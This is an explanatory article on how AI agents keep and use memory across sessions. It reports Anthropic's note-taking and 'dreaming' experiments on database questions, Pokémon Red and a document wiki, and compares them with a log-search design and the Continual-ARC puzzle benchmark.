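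The session-start text has to stay short because it takes up space in every session, any mistake in it affects every session, and models follow long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest of its memory. Dreaming moves details out of the session-start text and leaves links to them.

### From guesses to verified rules

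Anthropic tested note-taking on CL-Bench's database questions, which reward agents for answering correctly with few queries. The agent started a new session for each question and could access earlier work only through a folder of memory files. After answering, it learned the correct answer and could add to the folder.

An agent can learn from a wrong answer in four steps. It records the failure, guesses the cause, tests the guess, and saves the result as a rule. For example, an agent whose revenue figure was 100 times too high might guess that a column was in cents, and test this by looking up an item with a known price. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the experiments, describes how far each Claude model got:

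- Sonnet 4.6 stopped at guessing. Its folder held scattered files, each with a few untested guesses.
- Opus 4.7 combined its notes in one reference document and began marking which facts it had checked.
- Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections to the wrong ones.
- Opus 5 was the first to complete all four steps. Most of its entries gave a rule and how the model knew it was right, along with earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls.
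- Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also saved verified rules.

The table shows the average scores of the three models that completed the steps. The last column shows normalised gain, calculated with CL-Bench's formula using 1 as the highest possible score.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 60% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |
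| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |

If every answer was correct, Opus 5.5 used about five queries per question without memory and two to three with it. Asawa and colleagues had measured a normalised gain of only 11% for Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad on the same sequence, but in a different set-up.

Besides taking poor notes, Sonnet 4.6 read its memory files less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 read them first nine times out of ten without a reminder. Anthropic then told Sonnet 4.6 to read the files first and to test its guesses explicitly. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this raised its score from 0.364 to 0.641. Even with memory and these instructions, it scored slightly lower than Opus 5.5 did with neither.

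More specific rules could do harm. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory, probably because much of what models need for later questions, such as the right table or a working query, comes from successes. In earlier examples, a store that kept only successes left out warnings. Anthropic now gives its leading models only the general guidance to save a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping.

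### Playing Pokémon Red

In the video game *Pokémon Red*, players explore a large map and earn badges that mark their progress. Anthropic gave several models a memory folder and let them play. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file, and had earned four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 saved nearly everything, with a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time managing them. At one point it started a fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine, without making a move in the game.

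Fable 5 saved only what the game would not show it again. It left out the player's position and money because the screen always displays them. Its summary file held its current goal, plans for coming battles and its own rules for using the memory. Its other files held routes and tactics. Opus 5.5 used a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

This comparison is weak evidence of how much the notes helped. Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025 and is a far weaker model, so it would probably have earned fewer badges even with Fable 5's notes. Better tests would have been to give each model the other's folder or to run Fable 5 without memory. The time Sonnet 3.7 spent on its files is more direct evidence that excessive note-taking can hinder an agent's progress.

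Some of Fable 5's notes were also unreliable. After failing to catch an easy target with seven balls in a row, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the next throw. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. Catches are partly random in the game, so the success may have been luck. The note records a real event, but Fable 5 based the rule on a single case, much as the chemist's agent might after one copper slab.

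### A wrong note about a mountain

Another run shows what dreaming can correct. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. A player who drops off a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the road they came from.

Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but noted that the building was east of the mountain when it was to the west. When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, and recorded the crossing as done. It soon dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude assumed it had walked too far west and kept the false note. It fell three times, went back to an earlier town and never reached the next city.

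Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder with the false note. The model compared the note with the transcript, found that they contradicted each other, and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city.

This is one example, but the comparison is cleaner than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5 because both attempts used the same memory except for the correction. It also shows why the agent needs to keep its transcripts: reviewing only the notes would not have exposed the error, because "Mt. Moon is done" is consistent with "the Pokémon Center is to the east".

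### When a wiki helps

Anthropic's document tests are closer to office work. The largest used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company Anthropic had acquired. The files contained about 420 million tokens, far too many for a context window. Over 128 dreaming sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored them, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and measured what share of the grading criteria the answers met.

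| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the best wiki | 61% |

The wiki improved with more dreaming but never did as well on its own as ordinary search. It was useful mainly because it helped the agent search. With both, the agent also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. Whether this saves more tokens than building the wiki used depends on how often people use it. If each session had used 2 million tokens, an invented figure, the agent would have to answer 12,800 questions to make up for them. Better answers might justify building the wiki sooner, but the 8-point improvement is uncertain because it was measured on only 25 questions.

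The benefit was larger on 24 questions about company mergers, where agents met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. More than half of the questions required information from several files, and many called for judgement or arithmetic. The wiki gave no clear benefit on another legal task, where the agent could usually find each required fact by searching a single document. In an extreme case, the model turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page, 203-kilobyte wiki, so an agent using the wiki could have to read more text than the originals contained.

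How the agents wrote the wiki also mattered. In a simulated acquisition, several agents recorded contract terms in one shared table and overwrote one another's work. A report based on this wiki contained 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then had Claude reflect on the failures, revise the instructions for building the wiki and rebuild it. This time, one agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word, and the report contained all 57 facts. Claude revised the instructions after failures on the same task, so the perfect score may not carry over to other acquisitions. But the improvement with exact quotation is consistent with the puzzle experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in which models lost important conditions when they kept rewriting their lessons.

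### Searching the logs instead

Less than a month later, Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argued that most of this work is unnecessary. The post comes from Hatchery, a vendor, and proposes a memory design, so Hatchery has an interest in the result. Hatchery's agent can search and run database queries on a log of its past events. Kumar reports that this design matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that it worked better with more capable models. With strong models, dreaming added nothing to what the agent could get from the logs.

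His explanation is that a summary discards details before anyone knows which ones a later task will need. An agent that searches the log can wait until it has the question. Information theory supports part of this. If a model derives a note *N* from a log *L* and nothing else, then for any later answer *Y*,

$$I(Y; N) \le I(Y; L)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity provides about another. The note can't contain more evidence about the past than the log does.

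However, the inequality doesn't account for the work of finding that evidence. A single sentence in a note may combine facts from 50 places in a log, and an agent without the note would have to find them all again. This may explain why Opus 5 did better with a wiki and search than with search alone. Anthropic's test also used a company's files, while Kumar's agent searched its own history, so both results could be right. Many memory benchmarks use questions about past conversations, which a good search can often answer from one or two passages.

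The two designs are fairly similar in practice. Kumar recommends building summaries on top of a log that never changes, and Anthropic doesn't expect memory to entirely replace searches of the original sessions, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. They disagree mainly about how much to summarise in advance.

### Stored rules that never reached the model

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether agents could reuse what they had learned on ARC puzzles. Each of 25 rules came up eight times in a sequence of 200 puzzles, always with new grids and often after a long gap. The agent received a one-point penalty for each worked example it requested and for each wrong answer. The penalty for a puzzle it failed to solve was the maximum of 16 points.

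After the sequence, the researchers froze the agent's memory and gave it 100 puzzles with familiar rules and 100 with new ones. They compared its average cost, *U*, with that of a stateless baseline, *U*<sub>0</sub>:

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

The table shows the percentage of points that memory saved for two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. For example, if the baseline used four points per puzzle and the agent with memory used three, the saving would be 25%.

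| What the agent kept | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% | 25% | about 0% |
| Notes, with expert instructions on what to store | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| The worked examples, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| A program for each rule, run automatically | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

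Saving the examples worked better than letting either model write its own notes. GLM's main problem was retrieval. It had stored the right kind of entry, a rule in words for every type of puzzle, but the agent's program displayed only six entries at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was specified. The relevant rule reached the model on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped. Each puzzle came with an identifier for its rule, which the system that replayed examples used to look them up. Looking up notes the same way would have avoided the problem.

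The expert instructions told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it. They helped GLM greatly and did about as much for GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, which saved 62% to 72% in three different agent programs. With GPT-6 Luna, the standard prompts had produced no measurable saving in any of the three, and a general request to store anything useful had produced one in only a single agent program (42%). The models could therefore use memory well, but mostly did not work out for themselves what to store.

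None of the notes measurably helped with puzzles that had new rules, although these share many basic operations with the familiar puzzles. Only procedural memory, trained into the model's weights, carried over. Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles before training and about 50 afterwards. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the agent program, since untrained Qwen solved 31 with a simpler program. The training also required a stronger model for Qwen to imitate.

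### How a model's ability changes the value of memory

A weak model may be unable to use good notes. Even with notes written by GLM, Qwen made a measurable saving on familiar rules (34%) only when both models had the expert instructions. Sonnet 4.6 needed a reminder to open its files. A stronger model writes better notes and reads them more consistently, which should raise the value of memory.

A stronger model can do more without memory. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the database score without memory rose by 0.09, while the score with memory rose by 0.02 at most. Memory therefore helped the newer model less, even though its notes were at least as good as the older model's. With memory, both models may also have been close to the highest score possible in practice. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* found a similar pattern with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5.

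These results suggest that memory helps most when it contains information that a model can use but couldn't easily work out on its own. What a model can't work out depends on the subject. A better model may rediscover a general method within minutes, but it can't deduce how a private database labels its columns or what a laboratory measured last year.

### Which results apply to scientific work

None of these experiments involved a scientific task. Anthropic's database agents found out the right answer after every question, so they could quickly turn guesses into verified rules. The chemist's agent can also check a mixing fraction fairly quickly, because it can find out within minutes or hours whether the calculation converged. An agent that predicts which drug candidates will work may wait months for a result. Until then, it should mark its rule as a guess, as Opus 4.7 did with unchecked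 facts. Without results to check its rule against, it may learn as little as agents did in CL-Bench's disease sequence.

Fable 5's small memory would suit a laboratory agent less well. Fable 5 could leave out anything it would see again on the screen, but repeating a laboratory measurement may cost thousands of dollars or use up the last of a sample. A scientific agent should keep such results even if it seems unlikely to need them. It can still leave out things it can easily look up, such as the installed version of a program.

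Dreaming should work in science wherever the transcript holds the right answer. If a mixing fraction of 0.15 is recorded in a note as a failure but the log shows that it converged, an offline review can correct the note. The review can't detect a mislabeled bottle, because the transcript contains the same mistake. The agent would need new evidence to discover the error, and would then need to find the notes from the affected experiments. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that identifies the agent and session behind each memory, which would help with that search.

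The merger questions resemble scientific work that combines papers, protocols and old results, so a wiki might help there too. Its pages should quote measurements exactly, with units and conditions. But each of Anthropic's tests stayed within one database, game or collection of documents. Continual-ARC did include new problems, but the notes that saved GLM 74% on familiar rules gave no measurable benefit on the new ones.
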